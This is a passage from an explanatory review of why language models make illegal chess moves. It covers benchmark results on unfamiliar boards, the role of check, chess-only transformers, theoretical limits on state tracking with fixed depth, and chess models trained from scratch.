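When GPT-5 was allowed to reason for longer, its illegal moves on random boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4%, a far larger improvement than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had brought. In the other two groups, they fell to zero. GPT-5 also used more tokens on less familiar positions, averaging about 3,400 on common positions, 11,800 on those from random play and 17,000 on random boards.

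Pleiss and colleagues measure move quality by centipawn loss, the drop in Stockfish's evaluation after a move, in hundredths of a pawn. At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 26 centipawns in common positions, 292 after random play and 537 on random boards, where they were no better than moves picked at random. The researchers describe this as a collapse of the model's strategic reasoning. But with moderate reasoning, the average loss on random boards fell to 186, which is still poor. The two averages for random boards don't cover exactly the same positions, because each leaves out those where the model's move was illegal.

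Pleiss and colleagues also conclude that reasoning brings less benefit per token as positions become less familiar, and that it mainly amplifies what a model already knows. This conclusion depends on the measure. They express the improvement as a proportion of the remaining loss, which makes a gain look very large when that loss is close to zero. In plain centipawns, with illegal moves scored as a loss of 1,000, each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by about 13 centipawns in common positions, 31 after random play and 33 on random boards. Reasoning also prevented more illegal moves per token as positions became less familiar. These results count against the idea that reasoning only helps a model retrieve known answers, but they don't show that it works better in unfamiliar positions, because common positions left little room for improvement.

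### Why check matters

The side to move is in check in 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the common positions and 3.4% of the positions from random play. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not.

A player who read every board correctly and knew how every piece moves, but never noticed a check, would move illegally in at most 0.4%, 3.4% and 54% of positions in the three groups. These figures leave aside other ways of exposing the king. Gemini's rates were 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6%. Ignoring check can't explain all of Gemini's errors in the middle group, but a large part of the rise across the groups could come from trouble with this one rule rather than a general breakdown.

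Pleiss and colleagues found that positions with the side to move in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the GPT models' illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. The highest figure was for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which failed in about 59 of the 270 random positions with a check (21.9%) and about 2 of the other 230 (0.9%). For this model, unfamiliarity alone caused almost no illegal moves. Other models struggled even without a check. When positions with a check were excluded, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 32.7% after random play to 51.7% on random boards.

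A language model can learn how the chess pieces move without learning that a check restricts which moves are legal. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess-only models on move lists that included replies to check, but did not train them to predict those replies. When in check, one such model gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model of the same size. The model learned the rule quickly once Marosi and Antal restored the missing training signal. With less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, a third of its probability had moved off the illegal replies.

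General-purpose models have certainly seen replies to checks in game records. They have probably seen far fewer examples where the position is given as a FEN and they must notice the check themselves, because FEN doesn't mark it with a "+" as SAN does. Trouble with check may also explain some of the late errors in the Kaggle tournament.

### Limits of the comparison

Pleiss and colleagues counted any answer without a legal move as an illegal move, including the 14.4% of Claude's answers that were badly formed. Most of these ran into a limit of 1,024 tokens, which Claude hit on 201 of 1,500 positions, 200 of them random boards. In each case it had started by reasoning in ordinary text, although its instructions were to give only the formatted answer. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate on random boards from 72.0% to 54.3% and hardly changes the other two rates.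 The remaining 300 random boards are probably easier than average, so 54.3% is not a reliable estimate either.

The three groups differ in more than familiarity. The random boards have fewer pieces, unusual pawn structures and a much wider spread in the number of legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues say they can't separate these differences from familiarity, because a position that looks like ordinary chess is also likely to resemble recorded games. They claim only an association between how familiar a position is and how well the models do.

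They argue that legality is still a fair test because the rules are the same in every position and checking a move follows a fixed procedure. They say a person who knows the rules should be slower on a strange board but no less accurate. They didn't test human players on the positions, but they cite a 2023 experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which novices and experts looked for double checks. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. This reasonably supports the claim about people, but legality still seems harder to judge on the random boards, because more than half of them contain a check and almost none of the common positions do.

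The format of the board may matter too. Tokens are based on frequent strings of characters, so the FEN of a standard opening may split into familiar tokens, while an unusual FEN splits into tokens that were rare in the model's training data. Pleiss and colleagues treat this as another form of dependence on memory. It differs from a failure to apply the rules, since a model that misreads the board could apply every rule correctly and still make an illegal move.

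### A chess-only model far from its training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion with a 270-million-parameter transformer. They trained it on about 525 million positions from Lichess games, each paired with the move Stockfish rated best. The model takes a FEN as input and chooses among 1,968 possible moves, and it can choose an illegal one.

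Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same color. Both can happen when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes a new piece. The researchers could then test the model on kinds of positions it had never seen.

| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles and game positions | 100% |
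| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colored bishops | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% |
| Boards with 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% |

All four errors in the unusual puzzles came from moving a pinned piece, one that cannot leave its place without exposing its own king to attack. The model handled the other 338 puzzles with pinned pieces correctly.

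Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, so memorized openings are of little use. The model chose a legal first move in 96.45% of 959 starting positions, but this is weaker evidence that it knows the rules than it seems, because the pawns begin on their usual squares and can always legally advance one or two squares. Mészáros and colleagues report 851 pawn moves, 695 of which pushed the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares. The other legal moves were 74 knight moves, and the remaining 34 choices were illegal. So when the model didn't move a pawn, its choice was illegal almost a third of the time. A habit of playing g1f3, whatever piece stands on g1, would produce errors like these.

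The model did better over whole Chess960 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, where 99.36% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in standard chess. The Chess960 games started after full-strength Stockfish had played ten moves for each side, so by then many positions may have looked more like ordinary chess. The quality of the model's play fell more than its rate of legal moves, and it finished third of six in the standard tournament but fifth in the Chess960 one.

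The model's Lichess ratings in the two games are almost the same, 1550 and 1571, but it faced different mixes of opponents. Its Chess960 opponents had an average rating of 2041, compared with 1572 in standard chess, and it lost 63% of its Chess960 games against 35% of its standard ones. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on remembered openings and so lose some of their advantage in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way in both games.

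Even in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96% of the model's moves were legal. But it came last, winning 107 of its 500 games. Its ability to make legal moves carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its ability to choose good ones.

### Reconciling the two results

The models differ most clearly in their training. Mészáros's model was trained only to predict moves from FENs, using hundreds of millions of them. General-purpose models learn chess mostly from move lists and seldom have to produce a move from a FEN.

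*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Tang trained versions of a small chess-only model that also reads FENs, and tested them on 300 checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the version trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish games. The two versions differed in more than the number of positions, because the first also trained for 20 times as long and on positions much more like the test. Chess training also improved the results of a larger model. RedPajama, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, made legal moves in 19.3% of the puzzle positions. ChessGPT, the same model after further training on chess games and writing, made legal moves in 83.7%.

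Tang interprets these results as evidence of pattern-matching rather than an understanding of chess. That may be right about puzzle solving, but 97% of the model's moves were legal on boards with more pieces of one type than it had ever seen, and pattern-matching would need very general patterns to achieve that. Broad training on boards may turn a large set of patterns into something close to the rules.

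The test positions also differ. Most of Mészáros's unusual boards come from real games and break one regularity at a time, while Pleiss's random boards break many at once. Mészáros's strangest boards also don't test the rule that caused the most trouble in Pleiss's study, that a player in check must answer it. A Chess960 game can't start with a check, and on the boards full of knights and rooks, White is to move and Black has only a king, which can't give check. The specialized model therefore scored 90.2% on those boards without having to answer a check. Nobody has reported its score on random boards where more than half the positions contain one.

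General-purpose models may also have trouble reading the board. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models 500 positions that violate the rules of chess, such as boards with a missing king, to see whether they would refuse to evaluate them. Rejection rates ranged from 44.2% to 96.0%. A model that accepts an impossible board may have misread it or may not know what makes a board possible, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

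GPT-3.5's results suggest that reading the board is a large part of the problem. In the four games from 2023 with the full list of moves, about 2% of its moves were illegal. When Pleiss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a FEN of some of the most common positions in chess, 62.8% of its moves were illegal. The versions and prompts were different, but the gap is very large, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if supplying the board made the task easier. The positions were familiar from games, but the model may hardly ever have seen them as FENs.

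A direct comparison would be simple to run on Pleiss's middle group, because every position in it has a known list of 20 plies. A researcher could give a model the moves, the FEN or both, and count the illegal moves in each case. The randomly placed boards can't be used this way because they have no move history.

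## What theory says about tracking pieces with a fixed number of layers

A model that receives only the moves and answers without writing anything first has to work out the board in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however long the game is. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence. Theorists have studied which kinds of state tracking are possible with a fixed number of layers, and tracking a chess board from moves in UCI notation is one of the hardest kinds.

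### Tracing one piece

The main line of the Ruy Lopez, up to White's tenth move, looks like this in UCI notation:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5a4 g8f6 e1g1 f8e7 f1e1 b7b5 a4b3 d7d6 c2c3 e8g8 h2h3 c6a5 b3c2

To identify the piece on c2, a model can find the last move that landed there, check that nothing has left since, and then identify the piece that stood on the square where that move started. The last move to land on c2 is b3c2, on ply 19. The piece had reached b3 on ply 13 (a4b3), a4 on ply 7 (b5a4) and b5 on ply 5 (f1b5). No earlier move involves f1, so this is the piece that began the game there, White's bishop. The bishop has moved four times, so the trace takes four hops.

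Each lookup also has to respect the order of the moves. The hop from a4 leads to b5, so the next lookup must find the last move that landed on b5 before ply 7. A search of the whole list would find the later move b7b5 instead, and the model would wrongly place a black pawn on c2.

The simplest scheme follows a piece through one move per layer. Suppose a bishop moves at plies 5, 7 and 13. Once the activations at ply 5 encode that the piece is a bishop, the activations at ply 7 can copy that fact in the next layer, those at ply 13 can copy it in the layer after that, and so on. Tracking a queen that has moved 16 times would take 16 layers.

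Doubling the distance traced back with each further layer is faster. One layer links each move to the same piece's previous move, so for a bishop, ply 19 points to ply 13, ply 13 to ply 7, ply 7 to ply 5, and ply 5 to the bishop's home square. The next layer replaces each move's pointer with the pointer of the move it points to, so ply 19 now points two bishop moves back, to ply 7. One more layer takes it four moves back, to the home square.

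Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that this works for a similar task. In their task, each hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token right after that occurrence. They showed that a transformer can make *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Moves the piece has made | Layers at one hop per layer | Layers with doubling |
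|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 16 | 16 | 6 |
| 32 | 32 | 7 |

They also trained small transformers on sequences of 100 tokens. Four-layer models managed up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the doubling construction, so ordinary training can find the fast method, at least when the task consists only of hops.

The simple rule fails for a few chess moves. The rook on e1 came from f1 on ply 11, but the last earlier move to include f1 is f1b5, when the bishop left, so the rule treats f1 as empty. The rook had reached f1 on ply 9, when White castled with e1g1. That string means castling only if the piece on e1 was the king, so a model has to identify that piece too. An *en passant* capture removes a pawn from a square that doesn't appear in the move's string. Promotion is easier, because UCI notation adds a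 letter for the new piece. In Walker and Lyons' example, e7e8q, the q identifies the piece as a queen, so the trace can stop there.

Much of the board state can be worked out without tracing pieces through many moves. The side to move depends only on whether the number of plies is odd or even. White permanently loses the right to castle kingside once e1 or h1 appears in the move list. A knight is easy to recognize, since only a knight can make a move shaped like c6a5. Pieces whose moves look alike are hard to identify, especially the queen, which can move like a rook or a bishop.

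In SAN the trace to c2 takes no hops, because 10. Bc2 names the bishop. The difficulty is instead in working out that the bishop left b3, which SAN doesn't mention. A model that fails to do this may keep a bishop on b3 as well as c2. The departure square is fairly easy to work out for bishops, since each stays on squares of one color. For other pieces, it can depend on much of the board, as in the earlier example of the two knights that could reach e2.

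### A shuffling problem inside a chess game

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, showed how hard tracking pieces in UCI notation can become by encoding another problem in a chess game. The problem is to find the final order of five objects in a row after a sequence of rearrangements. This task is called permutation composition, or the word problem for S₅, where S₅ is the set of all 120 possible rearrangements. The order of the rearrangements matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough.

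In the chess version, the five objects are a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Swapping the pieces on a8 and c8 takes 12 plies: Black plays a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8 and a6a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Black's moves all run in straight lines, so a rook or a queen can make them, and the text is the same whichever piece stands on a8. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. A simple program can therefore translate each instruction into a fixed string of chess moves, and a model that can tell whether the rook ends up on a8 has solved the shuffling problem.

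Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of such problems with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length. Some gates can check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. In NC¹, each gate reads at most two inputs, but the circuit may gain a few layers each time the input length doubles. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

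Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, as long as the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The S₅ problem is NC¹-complete, meaning every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. If S₅ were in TC⁰, the two classes would therefore be equal. If they differ, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can track every possible chess game in UCI notation.

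The proof starts from an artificial position, though one that a normal game could reach, and ignores draws by repetition. The official rules also end a game after 75 moves by each player without a capture or pawn move, which leaves room for only 12 swaps in a row. Merrill and colleagues also note that standard algebraic notation (SAN) may make tracking easier. Their translation doesn't carry over to SAN, because writing "R" or "Q" for each move would require knowing which piece is moving, which is the problem the moves are supposed to encode.

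### The unproven assumption

TC⁰ and NC¹ are widely believed to differ, but nobody has proved it (*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, 2026). Such proofs are very difficult. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), nobody has identified an explicit problem that TC⁰ circuits of more than a small constant depth provably cannot solve.

Widely held assumptions about hardness can fail. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Hundreds of studies had relied on this hypothesis, which held that for some problems computers can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. The same year, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof, found by one of its models, that the permanent, a relative of the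 determinant, has no efficient algebraic circuits, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. Also that year, two researchers noticed an argument in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication for a new lower bound on the size of general circuits, which grows only slightly faster than the input, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. None of these results settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

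*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also treats the separation as an assumption, but some of its results don't depend on that assumption. It sorts state tracking into four levels according to how a computer program would update its variables, and each level has a rough counterpart in chess.

| Kind of update | In a program | In chess |
|---|---|---|
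| Write once | let x = 4 | A castling right, once lost, stays lost |
| Overwrite with a stated value | x = 4, later x = 2 | SAN: Bc2 puts a bishop on c2 |
| Change according to the old value | x = x + 5 | The side to move switches after every ply |
| Copy from another variable | x = y | UCI: b3c2 puts on c2 whatever was on b3 |

Tracking pieces from UCI notation belongs at the hardest level because the text never names the piece being moved. SAN identifies the type of piece, so tracking its arrival is two levels easier, but its departure is harder to place.

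Which levels a transformer can solve depends on the precision of its arithmetic. With precision that grows with the input length and an idealized form of attention, it can solve every problem in the first three levels. If only the attention calculation has growing precision and everything else is fixed, there are problems even in the second level that it can't solve for inputs of every length. This limit holds whether or not TC⁰ equals NC¹.

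### Shortcuts

A transformer that had to update the board once per layer would run out of layers in most games. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how a model can track the same updates with fewer layers. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of updates.

The general method is to combine changes before applying them. In the Ruy Lopez example, plies 5 to 7 take whatever was on f1 to a4, and plies 13 to 19 take whatever was on a4 to c2. Nothing disturbs the piece in between, so the two changes combine into one, f1 to c2, and this can be done without knowing that the piece is a bishop. A network can summarize neighboring pairs of moves in one layer, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. For *T* moves, this takes about log₂ *T* rounds.

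Liu and colleagues proved that every system with a finite number of states has a shortcut with logarithmic depth. A fixed depth is enough for systems that break down into counters and simple memories that later inputs can overwrite. For example, the state of a light switch depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and one layer can count the flips. The S₅ problem doesn't break down into these parts, so it has no fixed-depth shortcut unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

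These theorems don't give a practical method for chess. In the general logarithmic construction, the length of the activation vectors grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions. A workable shortcut would have to treat the board as 64 squares, each with a few possible contents, and handle moves like e1g1, whose effect depends on which piece is on e1.

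In experiments on a wide variety of simpler systems, Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers learned shortcuts through ordinary training. But the shortcuts were brittle and often failed on sequences longer than those in training. A shortcut can give the right answer at every length seen in training without containing a rule that works for longer sequences.

### Two algorithms in trained models

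Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside transformers to see which method they had learned. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects, to predict the order of the objects after every step. Some models had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from scratch.

The models consistently learned one of two algorithms. The associative algorithm combines neighboring rearrangements into longer and longer blocks, like the summaries of moves above. If *a* with a subscript is the rearrangement at each step, the activations at position *t* and layer *l* hold the product

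a(t − 2ˡ + 1) · … · a(t)

which covers the last 2ˡ steps. The parity-associative algorithm starts with a cheaper fact. Every rearrangement amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and adding these up shows whether the final order is an odd or an even one. This rules out half of the possible answers in the early layers. The model then works out the rest in blocks.

Probing and intervention experiments both support this account. In the early layers, linear probes could read the final order only for short sequences, and the maximum length grew roughly exponentially with depth. In models of the parity type, the probes could also read the parity early on. Li and colleagues then changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the model gave a different answer, and restored the original activations for the opening part of the sequence at a single layer. In deeper layers, they had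 to restore a much longer opening to bring back the original answer, because later positions already contained information from the early ones. They found no sign of the straight-line pattern that updating the order one step at a time would have produced.

The two types also failed differently on long sequences. Both were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy dropped steeply. Models with the associative algorithm stopped getting the order and its parity right at the same length. Models with the other algorithm got the exact order wrong first and could still get the parity right on longer sequences. The associative models generally generalized better to longer sequences.

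The algorithm a model learned depended on its architecture, starting weights and even the order of the training data. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity version. Two models that play ordinary chess games equally well could therefore track the board in different ways. But Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either algorithm outside the shuffling task, and a chess move does more than rearrange a fixed set of objects.

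If chess models used a similar method, the sharp drop should come near the length of the longest games in their training data. Games of more than 30 moves are common, so such a cutoff wouldn't by itself explain illegal moves around move 30.

### More steps through writing

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes written reasoning as one way around the limit on depth. Each word the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so that layer can use a result that took all the layers to compute.

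In chess, a model could write out the board after every ply. Each update would then need only the latest board and one new move, however long the game had lasted. The moves a model writes during an ordinary game don't replace that written board, because "b3c2" doesn't show what is on the other squares, or even which piece moved.

The model has to write out enough intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with input length. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer of modest width needs at least *k* written tokens to make *k* hops. Deeper models may need fewer, but a short comment before a move is unlikely to replace a written record of where every piece is.

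Training also affects whether a model uses the extra steps well. Liu and colleagues gave transformers a scratchpad for writing each intermediate state and encouraged them to attend to recent text. The models then learned to update the state step by step, which made up for much of the weakness of shortcuts. However, an error in one written state passes into all the later ones. GPT-5 improved greatly with longer reasoning on positions supplied as FENs, but that result doesn't show whether it was using its reasoning to update the state step by step.

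### Networks that carry a board forward

A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it after every token:

h(t) = g(h(t − 1), x(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state after token x(t), and g is a learned function. An 80-ply game therefore gives the network 80 updates in sequence, even if it has a single layer. Chess suits this design because the board takes little memory to store. Each of the 64 squares has 13 possible contents, so the whole board takes about 237 bits. The network can overwrite two squares after a move without tracing a piece back to the start of the game.

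Some recurrent designs lack this advantage. Merrill and colleagues proved that popular state-space models such as S4 and Mamba are also limited to TC⁰. These models use a simplified update that is easier to run in parallel during training. In Mamba, the update can grow or shrink each stored number but can't mix it with the others, so it can't swap two numbers.

Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, multiplies its memory by a matrix that includes the term

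I − βkkᵀ

where I leaves the memory unchanged, k is a vector of length one computed from the current token, and β sets the strength of the change. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps two stored numbers. One of its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions, is then −1. The original version limits β to 1 and so rules out negative eigenvalues. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, the version that allows them can express all four levels of state tracking, even with fixed precision. *M²RNN* (2026) takes another approach, with a non-linear update to a memory in the form of a matrix.

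A network that can express a solution may not learn it from text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a language model that combines attention with recurrent layers, and gives chess as a natural example of state tracking. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the 7-billion-parameter version did no better than chance on the hardest level at any length, and neither did an ordinary transformer of the same size. The theory explains why hybrid designs might do better at chess, and Walker and Lyons found an advantage for recurrent models at small sizes.

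Repeating the same layers of a transformer is a compromise between the two designs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that repetition helped models handle longer sequences than they had seen in training, while making an ordinary transformer larger helped much less. But accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

### Why this doesn't predict failure at move 30

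The results about TC⁰ and NC¹ describe inputs that grow without limit. They imply that for any fixed number of layers, the model will lose track of the pieces in some sufficiently long game, but they don't establish how long that game is, and real games are short. Merrill and colleagues' construction takes 12 plies per swap, so a game of 40 moves per side has room for only six swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal estimated how much depth a given length requires. For any fixed system with finitely many states, they showed that a transformer can process *n* symbols with

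4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the 80 plies of a 40-move game, this gives 33 layers. An 80-layer model could reach 262,144 symbols. The formula shares a weakness with Liu and colleagues' general shortcut, since it says little about how wide the network must be when the system has as many states as chess.

They also measured the depth that trained models needed on a shuffling problem closely related to S₅. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the greatest length at which each depth reached 95% accuracy. The best fit was

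d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

for *d* layers and length *n*. By this estimate, about 15 layers are enough for 80 rearrangements, and doubling the length costs about five more. Adding width was far less efficient. In six-layer models, doubling the width extended the usable length by only about seven steps.

These numbers make it unlikely that a large model fails at move 30 just because it has too few layers. With 32 layers, even the slow method of tracing one hop per layer would cover most pieces in most games, if the model could use every layer for tracing. But it also needs layers to interpret the notation and choose a move, and it has to learn a tracing method that works during training.

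Trained transformers often fall short of what is theoretically possible. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed more layers for longer sequences even on a problem within TC⁰, where a fixed number might have been enough. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, transformers with 275 million parameters failed to fully learn the hardest level at lengths of 8 to 256 updates, even though they had trained on those lengths. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives two simple tracking problems with very similar structure and finds that transformers generalize to longer inputs much better on one than on the other, a difference that existing theory couldn't explain.

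On artificial tasks, the strongest models fail at inputs much longer than the first 30 moves of a chess game. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and all four fell to chance on the two hardest levels when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The moves of a 40-move game take only a few hundred tokens. The gap is large, though the lengths aren't directly comparable because chess updates are more complicated than the benchmark's.

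The piece-tracing argument makes a prediction that researchers could test on short games. If depth is the problem, errors should depend on how often a piece has moved as well as on the length of the game. The sequences e2e4 e7e5 f1c4 a7a5 and e2e4 e7e5 f1b5 a7a6 b5c4 a6a5 lead to the same arrangement of pieces, but White's bishop has moved once in the first and twice in the second. A researcher could add more bishop moves while Black moves a knight back and forth, and compare the results with games of the same length in which other pieces make the extra moves. If the model mainly lost track of the piece that had moved most, that would be evidence of a limit on depth. If it did equally badly whichever piece made the extra moves, the unfamiliar moves would be a more likely cause.

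## Chess models trained from scratch

Companies that build general-purpose models don't publish which chess games are in their training data, so a failure at move 30 could come from the data, the architecture or the length of the game. Researchers who train a model only on chess can change one of these at a time.

### Learning to move from 15,000 to 200,000 games

In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer from OpenAI, from random weights on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 recorded games. The games were in UCI notation, with one token per square, so the model predicted a move such as f1b5 in two steps, first f1 and then b5.

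This format lets researchers test the model with an unfinished move. If the text stops after "f1", the model has to supply a square that the piece on f1 can reach. In the example position from the first section, any of the bishop's five destinations would be correct. One test used the starting square of the piece that the player moved next. A harder test used a different piece that could also have moved legally. Each test had 1,000 positions, taken 51 to 100 plies into a game (roughly moves 26 to 50).

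| Training games | Legal answers, piece the player moved | Legal answers, another piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

The architecture and the test positions stayed the same, so the improvement comes from the extra games. A model that often makes illegal moves around move 30 may have been trained on too few games, even if its architecture is good enough.

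Toshniwal and colleagues also added piece labels to some of the training text, chosen at random, by putting a letter for the piece before the move, as in Bf1b5. The move histories in the test had no labels. With 15,000 training games, the labels raised the share of legal answers from 74.0% to 88.4% when the prompt used the piece the player moved. With 200,000 games, they did not help (97.0% with labels, 97.7% without). The model seems to have learned something from the labels that it could also learn from moves alone, given enough of them.

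The letters were also used to test more directly whether a model tracks where the pieces are. If the text stops after "N", the model has to name the square of a knight that can move. The model trained on 15,000 games gave a legal answer about 91% of the time, and the one trained on 200,000 games about 99% of the time.

Other versions of the model had less access to the game's history. One could attend directly to only the last 50 tokens, or 25 plies. Others used approximations of attention that needed less computation, and all of them lost accuracy. With 200,000 training games, one of the approximations, called Performer, gave illegal answers 4.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for full attention. We would expect this if the model has to look up earlier moves to identify a piece. For example, if a rook last moved when White castled on ply 9, that move is far outside a 25-ply window by ply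 60.

### Which illegal moves remained

Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal answers by the rule they broke. The counts cover the 1,000 positions in which the prompt gave the piece the player moved, and they exclude a few answers that weren't squares.

| Training games | The piece can't move that way | Another piece blocks the path | The player's own king is in check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
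| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more training games, the model almost stopped moving pieces in ways they can't move, such as moving a bishop like a knight. Avoiding this error requires only the identity of the piece on the starting square. Moves through other pieces and moves that left the king in check declined more slowly, and avoiding them requires the locations of several pieces at once. The piece labels also mainly reduced the first kind of error. With 15,000 training games, they cut those errors from 168 to 20, but the model still made 58 moves through other pieces and 38 that left its king in check.

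The harder test suggests that the model may have learned to avoid blocked paths and checks partly from typical moves, rather than as a general rule. After training on 50,000 games, it made about as many errors of the first kind when the prompt gave a piece other than the one the player had moved (15, compared with 16), so it apparently still tracked which piece was on the square. But blocked-path errors rose from 30 to 56, and moves that left the king in check rose from 25 to 71. Part of the rise in check errors came from the larger share of king moves, which are especially likely to break the rule. They made up about a third of the prompts in the harder test, compared with 13% in the easier one.

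More training data has since reduced illegal moves further. Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that, after training on millions of games, an 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and a 16-layer model 99.8% of the time.

### When the games stop looking human

All of these tests used games between people. *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess* (Stöckl, 2021) also tested models on games that began with random moves. Stöckl fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on about 100,000, 577,000 or 2.2 million games in SAN, then had them continue games until they made an illegal move. Some of these games began with ten moves from a real game and others with ten random moves.

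After the random moves, the models made only a few legal moves on average, far fewer than from the real positions. The random and real move histories were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. Stöckl sampled from the models' likely moves instead of always taking the most likely one, which would have made illegal moves more common wherever a model was unsure.

Training on more games improved results from both kinds of position, while larger models did little better than small ones. The models trained on the least data improved fastest at predicting recorded moves but were worse at following the rules, so a researcher who looked only at prediction accuracy would have picked the wrong models.

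Stöckl also examined one failure in Bobby Fischer's "Game of the Century". After a capture on the d-file, the model predicted a recapture with a rook or queen, but neither piece could legally make that move. Stöckl concluded that the model had represented the board incorrectly. A strong tendency to recapture could also have produced this error, even if the model had represented the board correctly.

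In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) tested one of Toshniwal's models on sequences of 10 to 40 random legal moves. The share of legal predictions fell steadily as the sequences got longer. Every random move also takes the game further from anything in the training data, so the decline could come from the number of moves, the unfamiliarity of the positions, or both.

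In the same study, a model of the board game Othello averaged 95% legal moves on random games. Its accuracy was down to 88% after 15 moves but rose again late in the game. Rohekar and colleagues note that the number of legal moves in Othello generally rises and then falls, and that memorized patterns may help at the start. Accuracy on random play therefore doesn't have to fall as a game gets longer, and we can't tell from the chess result alone why it fell in chess.

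### Predicting the board after every ply

Walker and Lyons designed Chess-World-Model so that researchers could vary game length and unfamiliarity separately. They trained models on 10 million human games from Lichess. Because the models label the board instead of choosing moves, their errors can't come from imitating weak players or from tracking the board correctly but failing to use it to choose a move.

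There are three test sets, each with 10,000 games:

- human games from a month that was not in the training data
- random legal games that continue until they end
- the same random games, cut to the lengths of the human games

Random games need to be shortened because they average 328 plies, compared with 69 for human games, as neither side is trying to give checkmate. If a model did worse on the full random games, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the strange moves or the extra length.

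To match the lengths, Walker and Lyons went through the human games from longest to shortest. For each, they took the shortest unused random game that was at least as long and cut it to the same number of plies. The two sets then had the same game lengths and 699,713 positions each. The match is still imperfect because only random games that lasted long enough could be paired with long human games.

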